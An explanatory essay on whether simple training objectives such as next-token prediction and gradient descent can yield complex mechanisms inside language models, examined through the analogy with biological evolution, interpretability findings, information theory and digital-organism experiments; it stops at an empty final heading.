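# Can simple training objectives produce complex internal mechanisms? The analogy between evolution and gradient descent in language models

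## What is being compared when training is likened to evolution?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly estimating which word or piece of a word should come next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which programmers do not choose. Training starts the weights at random values and adjusts them over a vast quantity of text to improve the estimates. Anthropic (2025), the company behind the Claude models, writes that the strategies its models acquire in this way "arrive inscrutable to us", and that its developers do not understand how the models do most of what they do. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to find out, often compare training with biological evolution.

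*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison in a few sentences of its introduction. The basic principles of evolution are straightforward, yet the biological mechanisms it has produced are "spectacularly intricate". Likewise, simple training algorithms designed by humans produce language models whose internal mechanisms "appear to be quite complex". The paper investigates one model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, and offers the comparison as a reason for working the way biologists work. It also warns readers not to take too literally a related parallel between living cells and the units found inside models.

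### The training rule

Models read and write tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. Next-token prediction is the task of assigning a probability to every token that might come next, given the text so far. One of the prompts in the 2025 paper, completed with its answer, will do as an example: "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin." At each position the model puts out its probabilities, and the training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. With invented probabilities for the last four words, and treating each word as one token, the sums look like this:

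| Token that came next | Probability the model gave it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| containing | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Dallas | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| is | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Austin | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The loss is the average penalty, here 1.91. In general, for a text of N tokens:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens)

A model that gave "Austin" a probability of 0.90 instead of 0.60 would bring the average down to 1.81. To assign that higher probability, it would need some way of getting from Dallas to the capital of Texas. The penalty on "Dallas" is harder to reduce because nothing earlier in the sentence settles which city the writer had in mind, so even an excellent model has a loss above zero. The loss is the training objective, the quantity that training optimises, which the finished model may or may not represent or pursue.

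Gradient descent is the method that lowers the loss. For every weight, the training program calculates how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly, and then moves the weight a little way in the downhill direction:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

If a weight is 0.30, the slope is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the new weight is 0.28, and that change alone should lower the loss by about 0.04. The program updates all the weights at once. The method is "stochastic" when the program estimates the slopes from a sample of the data, as is usual. Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* puts the total number of changes at "trillions of tiny tweaks". Developers sometimes save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints. A number called the random seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights.

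### The parts of the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this design in a way that interpretability researchers have used widely since. A table called the embedding turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to it. The running sum is called the residual stream. It does no processing itself, but the layers communicate through it. At the end, another table, the unembedding, turns the vector into a score for each possible next token.

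The layers come in two types that alternate. Attention layers contain attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. If x_j is the vector at position j, a head adds the following to the vector at position i:

output at i = W_O × Σ_j A_ij × W_V × x_j

The head computes A_ij, the weight that position i places on position j, separately for each text. Training sets the matrices W_V and W_O, which determine what the head reads from one position and how it writes the result at another. In the example sentence, a head could carry information about "Dallas" forward to the word "is", where the model has to produce its answer. The other type of layer, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works within one position. It consists of neurons, each of which applies a non-linear function to a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream.

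Most neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features, which are directions or patterns in a model's internal activity that stand for some property of the input or output. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions of "feature" without firmly committing to any. Its experiments suggest why neurons are so hard to interpret. The researchers trained small networks to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were active most of the time. When each feature was active only rarely, the network stored more of them by letting their directions overlap, which caused some interference. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. The researchers demonstrated it in toy networks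 and cautioned that it is unclear how far their results apply to real ones.

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing superposition by rewriting a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A circuit is a group of features or model components that carry out a computation together, along with the connections between them, such as one that goes from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others, and the output, on one prompt. "Mechanism" is the broadest term, meaning any set of parts inside a model whose causal interactions produce a behaviour.

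### Natural selection, and what takes its place

Natural selection requires that organisms differ, that offspring inherit some of the differences, and that some variants leave more offspring than others. Fitness is the average number of surviving offspring that organisms with a given trait leave. Suppose one bacterium in a hundred carries a gene variant that gives it 10 per cent more surviving descendants per generation. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation, and after about 48 generations the carriers make up half the population. New variants arise from mutations, which are copying errors that occur whether or not they help.

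An adaptation is a trait that exists because it improved fitness, like the pumping of the heart. A by-product is a side effect that selection did not favour for itself, like the sound the heart makes. Both terms can be applied to models if we substitute reducing the loss for improving fitness. The term "genomic bottleneck", also from biology, means that a genome holds far less information than the wiring of the brain it helps to build.

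Writers disagree about which parts of machine learning correspond to which parts of biology. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, a note that Olah (2021) calls rough and speculative, the model is an organism, training is a sample of "alien evolution" under pressures that the dataset defines, and interpretability is a kind of alien biology. Olah also compares the weights to DNA, and features to genes that compete within the model or species that compete for niches in an ecosystem. Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022), in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, instead apply the idea to the field's whole population of algorithms, which evolves as researchers develop them over the years. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, mainly argues that training does not resemble a person learning, because people have no separate training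 phase and do not need an entire internet of text.

The 2025 paper gives the plainest version of the analogy, in which the trained model corresponds to an organism and the training run to that organism's evolutionary history. By extension, low loss corresponds to high fitness and the training text to the environment.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Writers use the comparison to support three different claims: that a simple rule can produce complex mechanisms, that a mechanism need not resemble the objective that produced it, and that researchers should study trained models as biologists study organisms. They can easily shift from one claim to another, and this causes much of the confusion around the analogy.

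The claim closest to the original passage is that simple rules can produce complex mechanisms. Vladymyrov, in an essay on how models pick up new tasks from examples in a prompt, says outright that next-token prediction acts as an evolutionary pressure, and that models must develop internal "adaptations" because memorised patterns will not suffice. Toy systems provide some support. Wolfram Institute's *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?* describes an adaptive process that changes the rules of cellular automata, which are rows of cells that update by a fixed rule, in search of patterns with long lifetimes. A mechanism for long life typically appears in a simple form and becomes more elaborate as the process continues. This makes the general idea plausible but is not evidence about language models. Such evidence requires identifying a mechanism inside a model, interfering with it and checking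 that the output changes as expected. Because the claim is only that simple rules *can* produce complex mechanisms, a handful of well-tested cases would establish it, and Lindsey and colleagues offer theirs as "existence proofs". They do not claim to know how typical these cases are. Their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their published examples a biased sample.

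Hearts exist because animals with working hearts left more offspring, but an account of how a heart works deals with valves and pressure, not offspring. The corresponding claim about language models is that training on next-token prediction could produce mechanisms that are best described in other terms, such as one that settles on a rhyme before the line begins. Evidence for this claim has to concern what a model's parts represent and what they cause, because complexity alone does not establish it. Elhage and colleagues showed that a transformer with a single attention layer and no MLPs amounts to a table of which token follows which, plus rules of the form "if A appeared earlier and the present token is B, then C becomes more likely". A much bigger network could in principle hold a huge number of such rules, correcting and cancelling one another, and each would still be a statement about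 next tokens.

Josh Batson of Anthropic told MIT Technology Review, in remarks that Futurism reported, that tracing a model's internal steps is "very much a biological type of analysis" and "not like math or physics". Lindsey and colleagues compare their tools to a microscope and want to look with as few prior assumptions as possible, since training may produce mechanisms that nobody would think to test for. Naomi Saphra of Harvard takes a different lesson from evolution, that researchers should study how models develop during training. But the fact that a simple process made a complicated thing doesn't by itself justify any of these methods. Turbulent water flows intricately under a few equations, and physicists study it with great success by looking for statistical laws rather than cataloguing eddies. *Interpretability through two lenses* similarly recommends searching for simple principles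 underlying language models, to complement the dissection of their parts. Wolfram, in *What’s Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, accepts the parallel with adaptive evolution but concludes from the mathematics of computation that researchers can expect only limited pockets of explanation and no general narrative of what such a system does. The way to decide among these approaches is to compare what each lets researchers predict or control about a model that the others would have missed.

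### "Simple" and "complex"

The objective is simple in the sense that its rule is short. The formulas for the loss and for updating a weight each fit on one line, and neither contains any information about grammar, geography or arithmetic.

Very little else about a language model is simple in this sense. The training text contains a large part of what people have written down. The architecture matters too. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, only the embedding and the unembedding. Even if trained perfectly on the same objective, it can at best approximate how often each token follows each other token, so that "Barack" raises the probability of "Obama". GPT-3, by contrast, has 96 layers. In large models the residual stream can have tens of thousands of dimensions, and a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. These design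 choices came out of a long history of research, and Kaznatcheev and Kording want to explain that history.

Training also continues after pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict the next token of general text. In instruction tuning, developers train the model further on examples of requests with suitable answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, a person or a program scores them, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely. One commenter discussing *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's popular account of the 2025 research, objected online that "No user facing LLM today is trained on next token prediction". This is an overstatement if it means that pretraining has disappeared, but the commenter is right that next-token prediction isn't the only training these models receive. Claude 3.5 Haiku also went through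 later training, and Lindsey and colleagues found signs that this stage had combined more specific features from pretraining into a general feature for harmful requests. We therefore can't assume that next-token prediction produced a given mechanism in a finished product.

A mechanism is complex, as the term is used here, when it has many interacting parts and it takes a long description to explain how they work together. A large mechanism can still be simple. A table showing how often each of 50,000 tokens follows each of the others has 2.5 billion entries, but using it only involves finding the row for the current token and reading the numbers. In a transformer, the parts depend on one another. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) describes cases in which researchers switched off one part of a model and other parts changed their behaviour and took over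 its function, so a list of each part's job would have misdescribed the model.

The length of a description also depends on the units it uses. A computation that looks hopeless to describe neuron by neuron may have a fairly short description in terms of features, so it is hard to say how complex any given model is. Lindsey and colleagues report that a faithful account of even simple responses seems to need an "overwhelmingly large causal graph". However, they drew their graphs from a substitute model with 30 million features, which reproduces the original imperfectly, and they doubt that its components are the best units in the long run. The model and the choice of units may both add to the length, and nobody yet knows how much each contributes.

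## If the objective is simple, where does the complexity come from?

The training program applies the loss formula to text, and what people write depends on a great many facts about the world. A sentence about the state containing Dallas continues differently from one about the state containing Denver. A model that treated the two alike would give both the same next-token probabilities, and its loss would be higher than necessary. On this account, most of the structure in a trained model comes from the text, and the short rule only gets it into the weights. To test the account, researchers need to work out how much ignoring a difference raises a model's loss, and whether training can find the mechanisms needed to lower it.

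### The cost of ignoring a difference

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) gives a formula for this cost. It starts from a set of "world states", the situations that a text might describe or come from. Each state has a probability and determines how likely every token is to come next in a given context, meaning the text so far. An encoding sorts the states into groups. A model with that encoding can make different predictions for states in different groups, but in any one context it has to make the same prediction for all the states in a group.

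The theorem gives the lowest loss that any model could achieve with a particular encoding:

lowest loss = irreducible entropy + Jensen-Shannon excess

The irreducible entropy is the average uncertainty about the next token that would remain even if a predictor knew the state and the context fully, so no encoding can reduce it.

The excess is the price of putting different states in the same group. The best single prediction for a group is the average of its members' next-token distributions, weighted by how probable each member is. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far the members lie from that average:

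JS = Σ α_w × KL(P_w ‖ P_average)

Here P_w is the next-token distribution in state w, and α_w is that state's share of the group's total probability. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the extra loss from predicting with one distribution when another is correct. Averaging JS over all groups and all contexts in the training text gives the excess.

A Kullback-Leibler divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The excess is therefore zero only if all the states in each group have the same next-token probabilities in practically every context that occurs in training. So a model can reach the lowest possible loss only by keeping apart every pair of states whose next-token probabilities differ in those contexts. Dalla Riva says the parts of the proof are standard information theory and claims only that their combination is new.

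An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that half the writers in a collection are British and half are American, and that after the words "we took the" every writer continues with either "lift" or "elevator". British writers choose "lift" with probability 0.9 and American writers with probability 0.1. A model that merges the two nationalities can do no better than to give each word a probability of 0.5. A model that separates them can use the correct probabilities. In bits, which use logarithms to base 2 (one bit is 0.693 of the natural-logarithm units in the previous section), the average penalties are:

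merged: −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit

separate: −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) = 0.469 bits

excess: 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits

If the phrase occurs once in every 1,000 tokens, the excess averages about 0.0005 bits per token over the whole text. The pressure to separate the nationalities is therefore weak, but it may still matter, because a sample of a million tokens would contain the phrase about 1,000 times. Nationality also affects spelling, dates and place names, and the reductions in loss from all these contexts add up. A model that represents nationality once and uses that representation in all of them lowers its loss more than a model with a special rule for lifts.

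By the same arithmetic, if two states never lead to different next tokens in the training text, merging them does not worsen prediction, so there is no pressure to keep them distinct. Some differences in the world never show up in any text. Adding new kinds of text can create new distinctions for a model to keep, but Dalla Riva proves that it cannot make an existing distinction useless as long as some of the old text remains. If training favours simpler solutions, a model may also lose distinctions that improve prediction only slightly, since merging those would simplify it with the least harm to prediction.

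Dalla Riva checked the equation by calculating both sides exactly, first for small artificial sets of states and then for sets built from translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and the *Communist Manifesto*, with languages as the states. The two sides agreed, as they must if the proof is correct, so this checked the algebra and did not test any neural network.

In other experiments, small transformers trained on English, French and German had a higher loss on Italian and Finnish, and a higher loss still on the Voynich manuscript, a medieval text that nobody has deciphered. The models' predictions also diverged more from one another on Italian and Finnish, and most on the manuscript. This fits the theorem, but almost any theory of learning would predict that models do worse on unfamiliar languages.

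In a more informative experiment, Dalla Riva trained models on code in Lisp, a programming language where every opening bracket needs a matching closing one, and varied the proportion of the code that kept its brackets. The models were given no labels showing which code was correct. Dalla Riva then compared their loss on correctly bracketed code with their loss on the same code after shuffling the brackets. The difference was practically zero (−0.002) when the training code had no brackets, 0.46 when a tenth of it kept them, and 0.78 when all of it did. Next-token training was thus enough to make the models sensitive to a structural property once the text contained it. But shuffling also disrupts local patterns, such as how often one closing bracket follows another, so the result does not establish that the models tracked how deeply the brackets were nested.

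The theorem has two limits that matter for the evolutionary comparison. It describes the lowest loss a model could reach, and Dalla Riva says explicitly that it does not describe where gradient descent ends up. It also does not specify how a model computes its predictions. In this framework, a model separates two states if its predictions for them differ, whatever happens inside it. Even a lookup table would have no excess if it held the right probabilities for every possible context.

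A lookup table would be too large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table covering contexts of ten tokens would need about 10⁴⁷ rows, and almost none of those contexts would occur in training. A model with billions or trillions of weights has to use the same computations for many different contexts. This is a good reason to expect mechanisms of some kind, but we can't infer from it which ones.

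### Keeping track of uncertainty

The lift example assumed that the model could tell which nationality it was dealing with. Usually the text gives only partial evidence, so a good predictor needs to assign a probability to each state and revise those probabilities as more text arrives. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether transformers come to represent these probabilities, which it calls belief states.

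They generated training data with hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a simple machine that moves between internal states at random and puts out a token at each move. The transformer receives the tokens and nothing else. One of the paper's illustrations is a machine with three states that puts out a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and then starts again. An observer who doesn't know where in the cycle the machine is begins with a probability of one third for each state. After each token, the observer multiplies the probability of every state by the chance that it would have produced that token, moves each state on to its successor, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The first few updates are:

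| Tokens so far | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the random bit | Chance that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The best prediction for the next token is the same after "1, 0" as after "0, 1", but the belief states are quite different. The token after next is certain to be 0 after "0, 1", but has only a one in four chance of being 0 after "1, 0". A predictor that ignored this difference would do worse at that later position, even though the difference doesn't help it predict the next token.

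A recurrent network passes a summary of the past from each step to the next, so the best predictor must keep all the past information that bears on the future. This is less clear for transformers, as Shai and colleagues acknowledge. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens and recompute what it needs, so only experiments can show what it stores.

The main experiment used a machine called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about three states can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Plotting every belief that Mess3's tokens can lead to produces an intricate fractal. The researchers trained a transformer on the tokens, recorded the 64 numbers in its final residual stream for every input, and used linear regression to look for a flat, two-dimensional slice of this activity that matched the correct beliefs.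 They found one, and the fractal was clearly visible in it.

Regression on 64 numbers might produce a convincing picture by chance, so the controls are important. The match improved gradually during training. A regression fitted to 20 per cent of the data worked about as well on the remaining 80 per cent. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs so that they no longer matched their inputs, the regression placed every point at the centre of the triangle.

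Another machine outputs two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ. Its five hidden states give rise to 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same next-token prediction. The distances between the transformer's representations of these belief states closely matched the distances between the belief states themselves (R² = 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match). They matched the distances between the next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The transformer had therefore stored more information than it needed to predict the next token. The whole pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activity of all the layers.

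In these experiments, Mess3 is a very simple machine and the loss is a simple formula, yet the beliefs of an ideal predictor form a fractal. Predicting a process is often harder than producing it, because the predictor has to work out the hidden state from incomplete evidence. Some of the complexity inside a model may therefore come from inference and be absent from whatever produced the text.

Low loss alone doesn't explain the linear arrangement of beliefs. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand for the two-bit task. It predicts perfectly but does not represent the beliefs linearly. Nobody could therefore have deduced from the objective that gradient descent would produce a linear arrangement, and it took experiments to show that it did. The 2024 experiments did not test whether the transformer uses these representations to update its beliefs.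 *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) addresses that question and describes an algorithm by which attention carries out a restricted form of the updating.

Scale is a harder problem. The machines in the 2024 paper had three to five states and two or three tokens. For ordinary language, the number of states would exceed the number of dimensions in the residual stream, so a model could hold its beliefs only in compressed form. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) identifies one case in which compression loses no information. It proves that beliefs about two interacting agents stay independent if they start out independent, so a model can keep a separate list of probabilities for each agent. For agents with 10 and 20 states, that means 30 probabilities instead of 200. The paper reports that small transformers develop these separate representations,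 but it only hypothesizes that the representations drive the models' predictions.

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for belief states in Gemma-2-9B, a language model trained on ordinary text. Levinson grouped the features from a sparse autoencoder and found 13 groups whose activity formed a triangle or a similar shape with four corners. Features can form such a shape without representing beliefs if each responds to a different kind of text, so Levinson checked whether the position within the shape predicted the model's output better than any single feature did. It did for five of the 13 groups and for none of three groups assembled at random.

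Levinson then pushed the model's activity towards particular corners to see whether the text it produced changed to match. Only one group did well on both tests, and it seemed to track grammatical person, such as "I" versus "she". But it scored 0.419 for steering the text, and one of the random groups scored 0.358. Its advantage in prediction also disappeared in the middle of the shape, where a mixture of beliefs should matter most. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, and it is much weaker than the evidence from the small transformers.

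### Information from the environment

Biologists have described natural selection in much the same way. *Evolution of Biological Complexity* (Adami, Ofria and Collier, 2000) defines the complexity of a genome as the amount of information it stores about its environment. We can roughly estimate this amount by comparing the genomes of many survivors in a well-adapted population. A site in DNA can hold any of four letters, so it can store up to 2 bits. If every survivor has the same letter at a site because the alternatives were harmful, the site holds 2 bits of information about what works in that environment. It holds 1 bit if half the survivors have one letter and half have another, and none if all four letters are equally common.

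A genome gains information about its environment because organisms with unsuitable variants leave fewer descendants; random mutations alone do not add it. Adami and colleagues studied this process in digital organisms, computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for resources. The programs grew longer as they gained information about their surroundings, whereas a language model normally has to fit everything into a fixed number of weights. Adami (2011), in *The Use of Information Theory in Evolutionary Biology*, adds that a genome can lose information when its environment changes, because information about the old conditions no longer helps.

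In both cases, the complexity comes largely from the surroundings. The information is easier to identify for a model. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) criticises a closely related measure by Adami and Cerf because it may count features of the environment that have no effect on fitness, such as local patterns of mutation. Dalla Riva's excess avoids this problem because a difference between states contributes to it only if it changes the probability of some token.

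But information is not the same as an intricate mechanism. Adami and colleagues set aside structural and functional complexity to measure the information in the genome. Their account and Dalla Riva's theorem address how much information a process has to absorb, but not how it could assemble dozens of parts that are useful only in combination.

### Building on simpler functions

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) addressed this problem with digital organisms whose complete ancestry they could record. Each population began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could reproduce but do nothing else. Copying errors changed, added or removed instructions. Organisms that performed certain logic functions on 32-bit strings got extra processing time and so reproduced faster.

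The most difficult function, EQU, compares two strings and puts out a 1 wherever they match. Of the 26 available instructions only one performs a logic operation, called NAND, and EQU requires at least five uses of it in the right combination. The reward rose with difficulty, so that the simplest functions doubled an organism's energy supply and EQU multiplied it by 32. The researchers then changed which functions earned a reward:

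| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed to evolve it even though they tried more programs, about 21.5 million different ones on average, compared with 12.2 million in the populations where every function earned a reward. No particular simpler function was essential, since at least one population evolved EQU under each of the 36 reward schemes that left out one or two of them. The populations needed some useful intermediate steps, but they could reach EQU in many ways.

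The history of one population shows how the steps helped. The first organism in it to perform EQU had 60 instructions and differed from its parent by a single mutation, yet removing any one of 35 of those instructions destroyed the function. Simpler functions also depended on 22 of the 35, so selection had already kept many of them for other purposes before EQU used them. One earlier step was harmful. The mutation just before EQU appeared had disabled NAND and cut the organism's fitness by more than half, but when the researchers reversed it, EQU disappeared. Whether gradient descent could make use of such a setback depends on how its update rule differs from selection.

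One might object that the researchers rigged the result by rewarding the functions that lead up to EQU. Lenski and colleagues reply that evolutionary theory requires such rewards, because it has always held that complex organs develop through useful intermediate stages. That is fair as far as the theory goes, but the experiment shows only what happens when an environment rewards intermediate stages, and leaves open how often real environments do.

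Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, found that neural networks can depend on intermediate stages too. The inputs in their study are lists of numbers that are each +1 or −1, and the network has to learn to calculate an output from them. With three variables, the two kinds of task they compare look like this:

staircase: x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

product alone: x₁x₂x₃

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Staircase | Product alone |
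|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 3 | 1 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −3 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In the four rows where x₁ is +1, the staircase averages 1, and in the other four it averages −1, so a network that has learned only x₁ makes smaller errors than one that has learned nothing. It can reduce its errors further by combining x₁ with x₂, and further still by bringing in x₃. The product alone averages zero even if we fix any two of the variables, so a network can't reduce its errors until it uses all three together.

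Gradient descent can learn a product of three variables even without the steps, but the difficulty grows with the number of variables in the product. With 30 inputs, there are about 30 million possible products of ten variables. A search that followed a staircase of ten steps, trying every remaining variable at each step, would need at most 255 attempts. Gradient descent does not go through a list of candidates, but the comparison gives an idea of how much the steps help.

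Abbe and colleagues ran this larger comparison with 30 inputs and ten steps. They trained the same five-layer network, with the same settings, on each task. The network learned the staircase almost perfectly, acquiring its terms in order from shortest to longest. It made no real progress on the product alone. The researchers also proved that a special type of network, trained one layer at a time, can efficiently learn functions with the staircase property. Their evidence for ordinary stochastic gradient descent is experimental, and none of it concerns transformers or natural language.

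The comparison between these results and the digital organisms is ours, not a finding of either group. In both studies, a process that builds by small changes reached a complicated function when simpler functions were also beneficial, and failed when only the final function was. But no particular simpler function was essential for the digital organisms, whereas the staircase property requires every term to have a predecessor with exactly one variable fewer.

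A language model's loss resembles the environment in which all nine functions earned a reward, because it is an average over every token, so predicting any token better lowers it. A model can benefit from learning which words are common before it has learned any grammar, and from learning grammar before it has learned any geography. Text therefore plausibly offers many useful steps, but experiments on language models are needed to show whether it offers them for a particular mechanism.

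When the steps are missing, the model that training produces can be far from the best possible one. Suppose a text contains strings of 30 random symbols, each +1 or −1, and each string is always followed by a token that is the product of ten of them. A model that ignored the rule would lose a full bit on each of these tokens, almost twice the loss from confusing British and American writers in the earlier example. Dalla Riva's theorem implies that a model with the lowest possible loss must follow the rule. The failed run of Abbe and colleagues suggests that gradient descent might never find it, although that run used a different kind of network and measure of error.

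## Is natural selection the right process to compare with gradient descent?

The digital organisms of Lenski and colleagues changed through random copying errors, while a program adjusted the networks of Abbe and colleagues using calculated gradients. Mathematically, though, random changes selected for their success move a network in the same average direction as gradient descent under certain conditions. These conditions leave out much of what happens in living populations, and some writers think training has more in common with learning or animal breeding than with natural selection.

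### How random changes can follow a slope

Suppose that a model has a single weight, and that its loss rises by 2 for each unit by which the weight increases. Gradient descent would calculate this slope and lower the weight. A simple imitation of evolution would instead propose a small random change, or mutation, and compare the loss before and after. It always keeps a mutation that lowers the loss, and sometimes keeps one that raises it:

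probability of keeping a mutation = min(1, exp(−β × change in loss))

The number β sets how strict the test is. Suppose β = 1 and the weight is equally likely to mutate by −0.1 or +0.1. The program always keeps the first mutation, which lowers the loss by 0.2. It keeps the second, which raises the loss by 0.2, with probability exp(−0.2), or about 0.82. On average, the weight moves by (−0.1 + 0.82 × 0.1)/2, or about −0.009. It drifts toward lower loss even though mutations in both directions are equally likely.

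The general case works in the same way. Let the mutation ε come from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and let g be the slope. For small mutations, the loss changes by about gε, and the program keeps an uphill mutation with a probability of about 1 − βgε. The average step is therefore the average of all proposals minus a correction for the uphill ones that the program rejects:

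average step = 0 − βg × σ²/2 = −(βσ²/2) × g

The first term is zero because positive and negative mutations cancel out. The second contains σ²/2 because the average of ε² is σ², and half of that comes from uphill mutations. The result has the same form as the gradient descent rule, with a learning rate of βσ²/2.

With β = 1, σ = 0.1 and a slope of 2, the formula gives an average step of −0.01. Individual steps scatter by about 0.1, ten times the size of the average step. Over n proposals the drift adds up to 0.01 × n, while the scatter grows as 0.1 × √n, so the drift takes about 100 proposals to match the scatter. An exact calculation for a constant slope gives an average step of −0.0086, so the formula overstates it by about a sixth. With σ = 0.01 the error is less than 2 per cent.

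Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved the general result for networks of any size and design. Their program mutates every weight at once, each by an independent random amount, and tests the total change in loss. As the mutations shrink, the weights follow gradient descent plus random noise, and averaging over many independent runs removes the noise. They also considered the strictest test, where β is infinite and the program rejects every mutation that raises the loss. The average step still points downhill, but its length no longer depends on how steep the slope is. In the one-weight example, the average step would be about −0.04 whether the slope was 2 or 0.002.

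The proof requires the loss to be a fixed function of the weights, so it does not directly cover training in which each update uses a different sample of text. It also applies to a single network that keeps or rejects each mutation. Schemes in which mutations alter the connections, or in which networks in a population exchange information, do not reduce to simple gradient descent.

The researchers tested the result on small networks that learned to reproduce a sine wave. The first had 90 weights, and the average of 1,000 mutation runs closely followed gradient descent, though the largest weights differed somewhat. The second had eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights and biases, and averaging 100 runs gave essentially the same network as gradient descent. In a third test, with β = 1,000, single runs looked little like gradient descent, but their average was again close to it. When the mutations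 were too large, the results no longer matched gradient descent, although the networks could still learn.

Such an average is informative only while the runs stay close together. If half of them developed one mechanism and half another, a network with their average weights might contain neither. Whitelam and colleagues found that the match lasts longer when the mutations are smaller, but nobody has shown that it would last through a language model's training.

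The two methods also need very different amounts of computation. Suppose a network has a billion weights with equally steep slopes, and the program uses the strictest test. The formulas in the proof imply that the drift in any one weight would match its scatter only after about 3 billion proposals, each of which requires measuring the loss. The loss would start to fall much sooner, because tiny drifts in many weights add up. But gradient descent gets all billion slopes from one backward pass through the network, which takes roughly as much computation as two forward passes.

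### The selection gradient

Training a network by keeping or rejecting one mutation at a time corresponds to evolution in an unusual population, where each mutation either spreads to every member or disappears before the next one arises. Even there, the odds of a mutation being kept would differ, because most helpful mutations die out by chance while they are rare. A mutation that raises fitness by 1 per cent has only about a 2 per cent chance of spreading through a large population.

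In 1979 the biologist Russell Lande derived an equation for populations whose members vary in several traits at once:

change in average traits = G × selection gradient

The selection gradient lists how steeply the logarithm of the population's average fitness rises with the average of each trait. G is a table of the population's heritable variation. It contains the variance of each trait and the covariance of each pair of traits, which measures how much the two vary together.

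Take an invented population of birds in which longer beaks and shallower beaks both improve survival. The selection gradient is +0.2 for length and −0.1 for depth. Each trait has a heritable variance of 0.5, but the genes that lengthen beaks also tend to deepen them, so the covariance is 0.4. The changes in one generation are:

length: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.4 × (−0.1) = +0.06

depth: 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (−0.1) = +0.03

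Beaks get deeper even though selection favours shallower ones, because the population has too few birds with long, shallow beaks. The population moves uphill in fitness overall, but not in the steepest direction.

G therefore scales each step, as a learning rate does. If every trait had the same variance and no two traits varied together, the equation would describe ordinary gradient ascent, which is gradient descent with the sign reversed. Many training programs also depart from the steepest direction, because they adjust each weight's learning rate according to the size of its recent gradients. But G depends on which variants exist in the population, and selection can use them up. Lande's equation also assumes that heritable variation follows bell curves and that a trait's effect on fitness does not depend on how common the trait is.

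In *information geometry 16*, the mathematician John Baez shows that a population gains information faster when its members differ more in fitness. In his formula, the variance in fitness equals the square of that rate. If every member has the same fitness, selection can't improve the population, even if much fitter members are possible. Gradient descent can improve a single model without such variety because the program calculates what a slightly different model would do.

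Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theory of Evolution as Multilevel Learning*, take the formal match much further. They treat loss as the equivalent of fitness and regard all evolution as a kind of learning algorithm. But they assume, as their first principle, that every evolving system has a loss function which evolution minimises, so their theory isn't independent evidence that evolution and training are alike. Lande's equation is better support because biologists can measure the selection gradient and G in a real population and compare the predicted change with the change that occurs.

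### Where the two processes differ

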